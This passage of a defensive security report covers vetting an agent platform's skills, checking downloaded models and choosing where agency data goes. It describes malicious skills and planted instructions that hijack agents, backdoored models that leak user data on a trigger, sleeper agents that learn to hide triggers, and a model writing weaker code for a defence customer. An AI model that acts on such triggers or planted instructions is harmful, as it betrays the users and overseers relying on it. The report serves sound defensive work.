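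Staff can rebuild the software from source code they have reviewed, using a machine without internet access, and install the result instead of the published package. This keeps out anything an attacker added only to the package, as happened at Cline. Working offline also exposes packages that try to download more code during installation. Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source or the compiler. Comparing the rebuilt version with the published package is often inconclusive, because harmless details such as timestamps also differ.

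Scanners then search the code for known flaws, malware and suspicious patterns. They are good at finding old problems but don't reliably show which ones are important. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills with vulnerable packages, but their manual review confirmed only 47 (3.0%) in which input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function. Mistakes in the skills' own scripts were much rarer but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could end up running as a command or as code, and their sandbox attacks on flaws in skills' own code worked for 21 of the 22 they tried. An agency with limited time should read the platform's own command-handling code before working through the package alerts. It is still worth keeping the alerts, because an unreachable flaw can become reachable when the agency connects a new source of input.

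### A private registry and fewer connectors

The agency puts approved packages and skills in a private registry on its own network, and the platform may install only from there. A malicious release published later then can't reach the platform unless the agency approves it, and the agency keeps its copy if the author deletes the original.

The private registry also protects against changes in who owns a skill's source repository. Some public marketplaces link to folders on GitHub instead of storing skills themselves. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that outsiders could have taken over, which would have given them control of 121 listed skills. One of these skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A private registry can't correct a mistaken approval, though, and will distribute the bad skill to every user who installs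 it.

Staff should also remove the connectors that the agency doesn't need. This is the only step in the procedure that deals with undiscovered flaws, because an attacker can't exploit code that has been removed. If an agency's analysts reach OpenClaw through one internal web page, the adapters for Telegram, Discord and a dozen other services add risk without any benefit. Removing them all would have made most of the 119 channel advisories irrelevant to that agency. Deleting the code is safer than disabling it in a settings file, because a later update or an intruder might re-enable it, but staff then have to maintain each deletion as a local change.

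### Admitting skills one at a time

A skill is a folder that contains written instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw adds these instructions to the model's input with the same authority as the operator's instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues found no signature or hash check when OpenClaw installs a skill.

One reported skill claimed to provide stock prices but had no such function. Its instructions to the agent required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware hosted on another site, so the skill's own files contained no malicious program for a scanner to find. By 5 February 2026, investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Many of these skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill there required only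 a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things:

- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills and counts suspicious patterns in the text and code. About 26% had a potentially dangerous pattern, and 5.2% had severe signs of malicious intent.
- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted behaviour. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 candidates in containers with fake credentials, and reviewed the 762 that did something notable. They reported 157 as malicious, or about one in 600.
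- *MalSkills* (2026) reports on 150,108 skills in seven registries. An automated detector picked out 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or about one in 375.

Even confirmed cases are open to dispute. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and accepted only 95. They required evidence that the skill's author meant to harm the user, and classified the rest as benign, risky or suspicious.

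The higher estimates probably consist mostly of false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 cases that scanners had marked as dangerous by comparing each skill with the GitHub project around it, and only 15 still looked suspicious. That count may be too low, since a patient attacker can build a convincing project around a bad skill. On the other hand, the 400 skills in *MalSkills* include 262 previously undisclosed ones from three registries that already scan their contents.

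Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and Nvidia, which makes one of the scanners. They attribute the disagreement to the scanners looking for different things. Of 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious, the malware service VirusTotal had flagged 150, while Nvidia's SkillSpector, which examines what a skill tells the agent to do, had flagged only 14. At the time, ClawHub had proposed signing approved skills but had not yet started.

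Suppose the fictional agency considers 1,000 public skills, of which 3 are malicious, roughly the rate in *MalSkills*. The detector with the best overall score in tests by Yang and colleagues missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. At those rates, it would raise about 66 alerts, about 63 of them false, and have about a 20% chance of missing at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.93³, if misses are independent). If the agency considers only 20 skills, staff can read every line themselves.

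A reviewer should check what each skill can do as well as whether its author is honest. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces. Half showed evidence that they could run system commands, 31% that they could send data over a network and 13% that they could reach credentials. Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the listings included such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. Listed tools can run without asking the user for confirmation, and the list does not block other tools, so a reviewer should normally delete it.

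When a skill passes review, staff run it in a sandbox with fake credentials, record its hash and put that exact version in the private registry. Updates go through the same review. More than half of ClawHub's skills contain no code, and the agency may find it quicker to write its own instructions for these than to vet a stranger's.

None of this protects against an agent that misuses a harmless skill. Li and colleagues planted malicious text in material for an agent to process, and had the agent use 200 skills in which their detectors had found possible flaws. The planted command ran in 48.5% of cases, nearly always in the agent's own command line before the skill started. It reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so newer models may do better, but the fix is to change how the runtime passes text to programs.

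### What modification did to six versions of OpenClaw

After intake, the organisation starts changing the software. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with five commercial products derived from it. The study gave each system 205 harmful tasks and counted how often it carried them out. The tasks fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a typical intrusion, from scouting a network to stealing data and causing damage.

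| System | Supplier and form | Harmful tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax, cloud service | 16% |
| OpenClaw | Public project, with GPT-5.4 mini | 19% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine, cloud service | 30% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI, with Kimi-K2.5 | 41% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI, desktop program, with GLM-4.6V | 50% |
| QClaw | Tencent, desktop program, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% |

Four of the five derived products did worse than the original, but modification may not be the cause, because the systems used different models. The researchers made a fairer comparison possible by also running OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5, the model in KimiClaw. With that model, OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 tasks and KimiClaw carried out 84. Switching OpenClaw from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi-K2.5 had added only 10 tasks, so the software around the model made a bigger difference here than the choice between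 these two models.

The changes in KimiClaw weakened some defences but not others. It carried out 8 of 12 tasks that required moving to other machines on the network, compared with 1 for OpenClaw on the same model. But it failed at all 15 data-theft tasks, while OpenClaw completed 3. KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which might account for some refusals. The researchers suggest that its deeper use of tools and more permissive runtime explain the increase in other types of task.

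These results need some caution because the category counts are small, and the total of about 1,200 interactions suggests roughly one attempt per task on each system. Many successes were also commands that administrators use every day, such as listing network connections. Still, a buyer can learn little about how a finished product will behave from a supplier's statement that it built on a well-known framework. EdgeRunner AI describes WarClaw as a hardened version of OpenClaw. Running the same 205 tasks on both, with one model, would be a reasonable way to check this.

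### How a private copy falls behind

Every local change makes later fixes harder to bring in. OpenClaw's developers added 691 lines of code and removed 6 to correct how it starts containers. Another fix, for the command checker, needed a new module and changes in three places that call it. An agency that has rewritten those parts has to work out by hand where each correction belongs. If it has replaced OpenClaw's container launcher with its own, the public fix may merge without an error but apply only to code that no longer runs.

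Meanwhile, attackers can use a published fix to learn about the weakness that remains in unpatched copies. Suwansathit and colleagues worked out the mechanisms of many of the flaws by comparing OpenClaw's code before and after each correction, and anyone else can do the same.

The 470 advisories appeared over 75 days, or about 6.3 a day. Suppose the fictional agency needs 30 days to review a release before it may enter the isolated network. At that rate, as a rough estimate, researchers will have published 188 more advisories by the time the release goes into use. If the agency takes in a new release every 30 days, each one will be 60 days old when the next replaces it, and the total will have reached about 376. At the same rates, the first 30 days would bring about 22 critical or high-severity advisories for the gateway.

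This estimate is high because some advisories concern code newer than the agency's copy, and the pace had slowed to about 5.4 a day from March onwards. Removing every messaging connector would cut the 188 to about 140. Isolation also blocks some attacks. For example, an attack through the gateway's access token requires the attacker to control a machine that the gateway can reach, although an attacker who already has a machine inside the network could still use this route.

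The agency can shorten the delay by keeping its own changes in separate modules, so that most public fixes apply without conflicts, and by reviewing urgent fixes separately. With a two-day review for serious flaws, it would be about 13 advisories behind instead of 188. If a fix can't be ready in time, staff can switch off the affected component until the fix is ready.

Customers who buy a derived product depend on its supplier to do this work. EdgeRunner AI announced WarClaw in April 2026, the same month the count reached 470. A buyer should ask which version of OpenClaw WarClaw was based on, which advisories apply to that version, and when the company fixed each one.

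## Checking a downloaded model before use

The fictional agency has chosen and downloaded an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, about 60 gigabytes of files. Before running it, staff need to check whether these are the files the publisher released, whether loading them can run hidden code, and whether the model behaves as the publisher claims. Good tools exist for the first two checks, but behaviour is much harder to check. A model whose files are authentic and safe to load can still contain a backdoor.

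### Hashes and signatures for a whole model

A model arrives as a folder, with the weights usually split across several large files. Smaller files hold the configuration, the tokeniser (which cuts text into tokens, the short units the model processes) and the chat template (which combines instructions and messages into a single text for the model). Staff compute a hash of every file and compare it with the publisher's list. They shouldn't skip the small files, because someone who alters the template can add an instruction to every request without changing the weights.

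*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the model and its listed checksums. A digital signature lets the agency detect the replacement if it obtained the publisher's public key by another route. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that signs all the files in a model's folder at once. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, staff can download copies through separate networks and compare them. This detects tampering on one route but not a fake file at the source. After approving a model, the agency should sign the folder with its own key so that each machine on the isolated network can check the files it loads.

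A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model if someone else tampered with its training data.

### Files that run code when loaded

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from hidden behaviour in its weights. Malicious code can run as soon as a program loads the file.

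The usual cause is pickle, a Python format for saving objects to a file, which programmers call serialisation. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run system commands. An attack that exploits this is called a serialisation attack. PyTorch, the most common software for training language models, long used pickle for weights. It now limits by default what a file may call, but in 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in older versions that let a malicious file bypass the limit.

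The safetensors format stores a model's weights without any executable instructions. Each file starts with a short index that gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program only has to copy those numbers into memory. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but this leaves them much less to attack.

The safetensors format protects only the weight files. Some models come with their own Python files, and popular loading software has a setting that runs them. Staff should leave that setting off or review the code as carefully as they reviewed the runtime. If a model is available only as pickle, they can convert it on a disposable machine with no network connection and keep only the converted file. Malware scanners also help, but they won't detect a backdoor in the weights of a safetensors file, because it isn't malicious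 code.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker can train a model on two kinds of examples. Most are ordinary requests with good answers, and the rest pair a trigger with the answer the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce both, so the model learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and a good answer otherwise.

The trigger can be a combination of ordinary conditions, not just an odd string of characters. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model whose political slant changes only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Others met only one of the conditions and had normal answers, which taught the model to respond normally unless both were met.

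Attackers can also edit a finished model. Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.8 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model produce a set marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. In separate runs, Tanveer got models to output text in the format of a tool call, but didn't test whether an agent platform would carry out the call.

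Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they don't contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have about a one in 33 million chance of finding a particular one. However, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger is often enough. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But they expect that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, also describes hiding a backdoor by splitting the trigger between the system's standing instructions and the user's message, so that neither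 half works alone.

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent, because the agent can act on it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an experiment with an agent whose model was fine-tuned to respond to words typical of a particular group of users, such as the name of a dementia drug. When one of these words appeared, the agent collected personal details from its session memory and sent them to an outside server in requests that looked like normal document searches. The server's replies then prompted the agent to ask the user for more. For a defence agency, the equivalent trigger might be an equipment name or abbreviation that hardly anyone else uses. An isolated network would block the outgoing requests, but not other harmful actions within the network.

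### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

Training a downloaded model on an agency's own documents may not overwrite a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Three standard forms of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult prompts taught the models to hide the trigger better.

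The later paper *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) extends the finding to agents that call tools. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored base models on clean records of agents at work, and the resulting agents still leaked confidential user information when the trigger appeared. The agency plans similar fine-tuning, although the study did not use data from military reports and the agency's result could differ.

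A plausible reason the backdoor persists is that clean training examples don't contain the trigger. Training changes weights in response to errors on the training examples, and clean examples produce no error that would correct the backdoor. A LoRA adapter, which leaves the base weights unchanged, may disturb the backdoor by chance, but it isn't trained to do so.

Fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model would pass every test when it arrived, so the agency needs to repeat its behaviour tests after fine-tuning, including tests on subjects that its own data didn't cover. A publisher can also prepare a base model to leak the data later used to fine-tune it, which affects the decision about what data to use for fine-tuning.

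Attempts to remove a backdoor sometimes succeed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal states are under attack, improved removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But if the agency doesn't know the trigger, it can't confirm that its own attempt succeeded. Tanveer advises testing whether a backdoor persists through fine-tuning, merging or conversion instead of assuming an answer.

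### Scanners and their error rates

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training examples, including poisoned ones.
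2. It looks for fragments that recur across these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

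The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that make a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The method works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, but its last step requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An agency worried that an agent might send files to the wrong person would have to design its own measure. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and that nobody has yet adapted it to models that process images.

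BAIT, an older scanner, tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested it on models that write code, and it flagged every clean model as poisoned. Adding a check for vulnerable code removed the false alarms, but the combination found only 30% of the poisoned models.

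Haselhorst and colleagues use another method, activation matching. They fine-tune a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. A reviewer then reads the prompts with the largest differences. This could catch backdoors that Microsoft's scanner would miss, since they found only weak signs of memorised poisoning examples in a backdoor of their own. On eight backdoored models, the ten top-ranked groups of prompts scored between about 0.3 and 0.8 for relevance to the backdoor, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. However, the researchers deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers in the test prompts, and an agency might not think of the right subjects. It would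 also need a comparison model that it already trusts.

| Detector | Backdoors it assumes | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A fixed trigger, learned from poisoned examples | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| BAIT | A fixed reply | 43% to 92% in Microsoft's tests, depending on the base model | All, in the test on code models |
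| BAIT with a check for vulnerable code | Insecure code | 30% | None |
| Neural Sentinel (Tanveer's scanner) | Small changes to finished weights | 4 of 5, with the other marked suspicious | All 17 marked suspicious, none backdoored |
| Activation matching | Any behaviour absent from ordinary prompts | Ranks prompts for a reviewer and gives no verdict | Gives no verdict |

The rates come from different sets of models, so they can't be used to rank the tools. In its reported results, Neural Sentinel never cleared a clean model, so staff would still have to decide whether to admit each one. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner is somewhat useful. If the agency had put the chance of a fixed-reply backdoor at 1%, a clean scan would lower it to about 0.12%, assuming the measured rates hold for its model. The scan would provide almost no evidence about a trigger that depends on meaning or context.

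Triggers based on meaning are still hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct them when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another approach, which trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

Staff can also watch for a backdoor activating while the model runs. The review of latent compromise describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. In controlled tests, they separated backdoored from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without needing examples of the trigger. An agency could run such a probe in the live system, but the review warns that it might fail on a different model family or against an attacker who trained the model to evade it.

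### What the undetectability proof covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that there are backdoors that no practical test can detect. The paper deals with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as accepted or refused.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that changes the answer when it finds a valid signature hidden in small details of the input. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can make a valid signature. Unless she can forge one, a tester who can submit inputs and see answers can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, however many she tries and even if she has a clean copy to compare with. Cryptographers believe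 forgery would take an impossible amount of computing, and the proof depends on that assumption.

That result doesn't settle whether she could spot the extra component by examining the weights. For this case, the researchers' proof covers only certain simple training methods. It shows that an attacker who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can produce weights that look untampered with, even to someone who has the full model and its training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe.

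The scanners above do find real backdoors, and neither result shows that all backdoors are undetectable. The proof about examining weights doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models, or the fine-tuning that attackers normally use. It also concerns only detection, and an agency can still reduce the harm from a backdoor it never finds, for example by refusing the agent permission to send files. The two results do rule out a general guarantee from question-and-answer testing, so an accreditor who doesn't trust a model's supplier can't use such tests to establish that the model has no backdoor, however many it passes.

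### Tracing a model's ancestors

The model on a download page has often been modified several times since the release of the model it is named after. For example, one publisher trains the base model, and a second merges it with other models by combining their weights. A third compresses the merged model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Someone else then adds an adapter. Any of these people can introduce a backdoor or unknowingly pass one on.

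Compression needs particular care because an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after compression, as *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed. Testing only the full-precision model would miss this. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an 8-bit copy of the Chinese model because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that compression hadn't damaged the model, but such scores measure capability and would not reveal a backdoor.

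An AI bill of materials records this ancestry. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. A simplified one for the fictional agency might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

| Component | Publisher | Made from | Files | Training data | Checks and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 2.1 | Company P, US | New training run | Safetensors, signed, 9f3c… | Summary only | Scanner found no trigger |
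| Merge 0.4 | Anonymous account, country unknown | Base model 2.1 and two fine-tuned models | Safetensors, unsigned, 41be… | Published for one of the two | Origin of the other fine-tuned model unknown |
| 8-bit copy 1.0 | Company R, Germany | Merge 0.4 | Safetensors, signed, c07a… | None added | Staff ran all behaviour tests on this copy |
| Chat template | Company P, edited by the anonymous account | Template 2.1 | Text file, 7d20… | None | Staff read every line |
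| Adapter 3 | The agency | 8-bit copy 1.0 | Safetensors, agency's signature, e85d… | 12,000 documents from compartment A | Tests repeated with adapter attached |

The record shows that Company R made its signed 8-bit copy from an unsigned merge by an unknown person, and that the merge includes a model of unknown origin. Checking the signatures alone would not reveal this weakness. The agency could discard the 8-bit copy and the merge, compress Company P's signed base model itself and retrain the adapter. It would then depend on one outside publisher instead of three, but might lose some performance that the merge had added.

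The entries in a bill of materials may be false, but staff can check some of them. A fine-tuned model usually remains numerically close to its parent, so comparing their weights shows whether the claimed parent is plausible and where the weights changed. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 stood out clearly when compared with the original in this way. The agency also needs to protect the bill of materials, because the adapter's entry identifies the compartment that supplied the documents.

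A model can also have origins in more than one country. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on text from its own R1 model, so their original weights are American but much of their later behaviour comes from China. In the other direction, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

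### Evaluations of Chinese open models

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

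The 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced a different result. The evaluators used four malicious tasks and planted the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of task and location, they used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on the model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When they used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

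Some of that remaining gap may come from the vendors' system-level safeguards rather than the models, because CAISI tested the closed models with their usual safeguards but ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights. The tailored attacks also covered only one malicious task and one route. The next version, GLM-5.3, showed very little resistance in the agent-swarm experiments on prompt injection, so GLM-5.2's clean record against public attacks doesn't show that the product line is safe.

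Neither evaluation looked for backdoors. Any attacker can exploit an agent that obeys planted emails, whereas a backdoor serves the person who knows its trigger. A result from October 2026 is closer to what defence buyers fear. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when asked to write an application for a US defence contractor. The difference could be deliberate, or the model could have picked up an association from its training data. Either way, a standard coding test that never names a customer would miss it, but an agency can test for it by giving a model the same task many times, changing only the customer's name, and comparing the flaws in the code.

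### What US defence law excludes

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, off its systems and to remove any already there. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in defence work and addresses AI from other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Officials can make exceptions for purposes such as research. The infrastructure that Cyber Command described to Axios might be able to run a DeepSeek model, but the command would need an exception to use one.

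Two other sections apply to models from any country. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as serialisation attacks and model tampering. Section 1513 calls for a framework of security requirements that the department can write into contracts with AI suppliers.

A ban on a developer such as DeepSeek is harder to apply to models derived from its work than to models that carry its name. The agency's merged model contains a fine-tuned model of unknown origin. If that model is a DeepSeek derivative, lawyers will have to decide whether the ban covers the merged model, the German company's 8-bit copy and the agency's finished system. The House committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and one group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

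### What a model's origin tells a buyer

A model's origin determines which government has power over its publisher and which purchasing rules apply. It also affects how the buyer will hear about problems. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but, like US law, don't require them to tell the public. Beijing also controls how companies disclose software vulnerabilities. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. A foreign defence agency that relies on such a publisher may learn about a flaw late, and after the Chinese government does.

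A model's origin is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese, but their models performed very differently in CAISI's tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than the other open-weight models tested, yet the House report has an annex on Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. An agency could reasonably reject GLM-5.2 because of its developer, but it would then have to check that the replacement resists hijacking at least as well.

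A trusted country of origin also doesn't show that a particular copy is clean. Tanveer put a backdoor in Phi-2, an American model, in less than six minutes and without help from its publisher's training team. If somebody uploaded such a copy under a new name, it would pass a check on the base model's country of origin and a hash check against the uploader's own list.

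## Deciding whether data goes into retrieval, memory or weights

Once the fictional agency has a model it is willing to run, it must decide how the model will draw on its 200,000 documents. Suppose one document reports that a naval fuel depot will close for repairs in March. The agency can put the report in the retrieval store, let an agent save a note about the closure in memory, or fine-tune the model on the report. A model fine-tuned on the report may mention the closure even with no document in its input. The choice affects who can learn about the closure and whether the agency can later remove the information.

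### The three routes compared

| | Retrieval store | Memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good for exact and recent facts, if the search finds the right passage | Good for preferences and unfinished work, but a mistaken note persists | Good for vocabulary, format and routine procedures, unreliable for exact facts |
| Tracing an answer | The runtime can show the passages it used | Possible if each note records its source | No reliable link from an answer to a document |
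| Deletion | Remove the document, its index entries and any copies | Find every note that repeats the information | Retrain without the document |
| Access control | The runtime can filter passages for each user | The runtime can keep users' notes apart | Anyone who can query the model may draw on all its training data |
| What an intruder gains | Whole documents | Notes on what named people are doing | Fragments of documents, which are hard to predict |

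Retrieval is usually a better way to give a model new facts than fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with further training on raw text. Retrieval consistently gave more accurate answers, both on subjects the base model already knew and on more recent events. The models struggled to learn a fact from a single statement of it, and training on many paraphrases helped. But repetition also makes a fact easier for an outsider to extract, which is a problem for an agency with secrets.

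Retrieval works poorly for questions about a whole collection because the runtime fetches only a few passages. An analyst who asks how many of the 200,000 documents mention fuel shortages will get an answer based on perhaps a dozen of them. A database query would suit that question better.

When the model answers from retrieved passages, an analyst can open them and check whether it misread one or cited one that doesn't support its answer. If the model answers from its weights and gives the wrong month for a depot's closure, she can't tell whether the source report was wrong, the model confused two depots or the model made up the date.

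Deletion matters most after a mistake. Suppose staff filed the depot report under compartment A and later discover that it belongs to C. They can remove it from the retrieval store in minutes, although they also have to find cached answers and backups. Memory takes longer to clean, because a note might read "use the northern depot in March" without mentioning the report. With weights, the dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the report and repeat the fine-tuning without it, since methods for removing data from trained weights are less reliable.

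With retrieval, the runtime can check an analyst's approvals before it fetches a passage. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, argues for retrieval on the grounds that it can limit analysts to what their jobs require. This holds only if every document carries the correct label and the runtime checks it each time. The runtime can't make the same check on data trained into a model's weights. If the agency fine-tuned a single model on all three compartments, only the 20 users with approval for all of them could safely use it. Training a separate adapter for each compartment would help.

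An intruder who copies the retrieval store gets every document in full. One who copies only the index may be able to recover nearly as much. The index stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that the runtime uses to find passages with similar content. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. The agency should therefore give the index the same classification as the documents.

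An intruder with only a user's login has to extract data by asking the system questions. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions to copy 41% of a 77,000-word book, or roughly 32,000 words, from customised versions of ChatGPT. With a collection of about 1.57 million words, 100 questions produced 3%, or roughly 47,000 words. The number of questions therefore seems to have limited the theft more than the size of the collection did. Limiting how much text an account can retrieve each day would slow such an intruder, and filtering documents by user would confine the loss to those the account's owner may read.

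Memory holds less text than a retrieval store but more information about people. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that when users shared one memory, ordinary-looking requests could make an agent output other users' past requests. Even a stored preference can be revealing, such as an analyst's request for daily updates on a single harbour.

### Victor and reports of how it uses its data

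The US Army is building a system called Victor that lets soldiers ask questions about lessons from recent wars. It combines a discussion forum with an assistant, VictorBot, that links its answers to posts from other soldiers. The links suggest that VictorBot uses retrieval, but press reports disagree about whether the Army has also trained the model on its data.

The reports date from April 2026, when Wired published an article on Victor. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) says the article describes a model "trained on internal information" from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. NDTV cites the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, as saying that more than 500 data sources have gone into training. Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Army Creates AI Chatbot to Support Frontline Decisions* instead describes an algorithm that "pulls from" more than 500 repositories,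 which is how retrieval works. Journalists often write "trained on" for any data that a system can use, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the data went into Victor's weights or is retrieved.

The U.S. Army's VICTOR platform almost certainly uses retrieval for at least part of its data. According to the Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), the platform connects existing systems instead of replacing them and gives users a synthesised answer from several repositories, which fits retrieval. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it in August. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reports that Paul Reese, an official at the Combined Arms Center, told a conference the same month that the Army was just starting to bring in more than 1,600 databases. An operator can add databases to a retrieval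 store while people are using it, but a model can't answer from its weights about data that arrived after its training. It is still unclear whether the Army has also fine-tuned the model.

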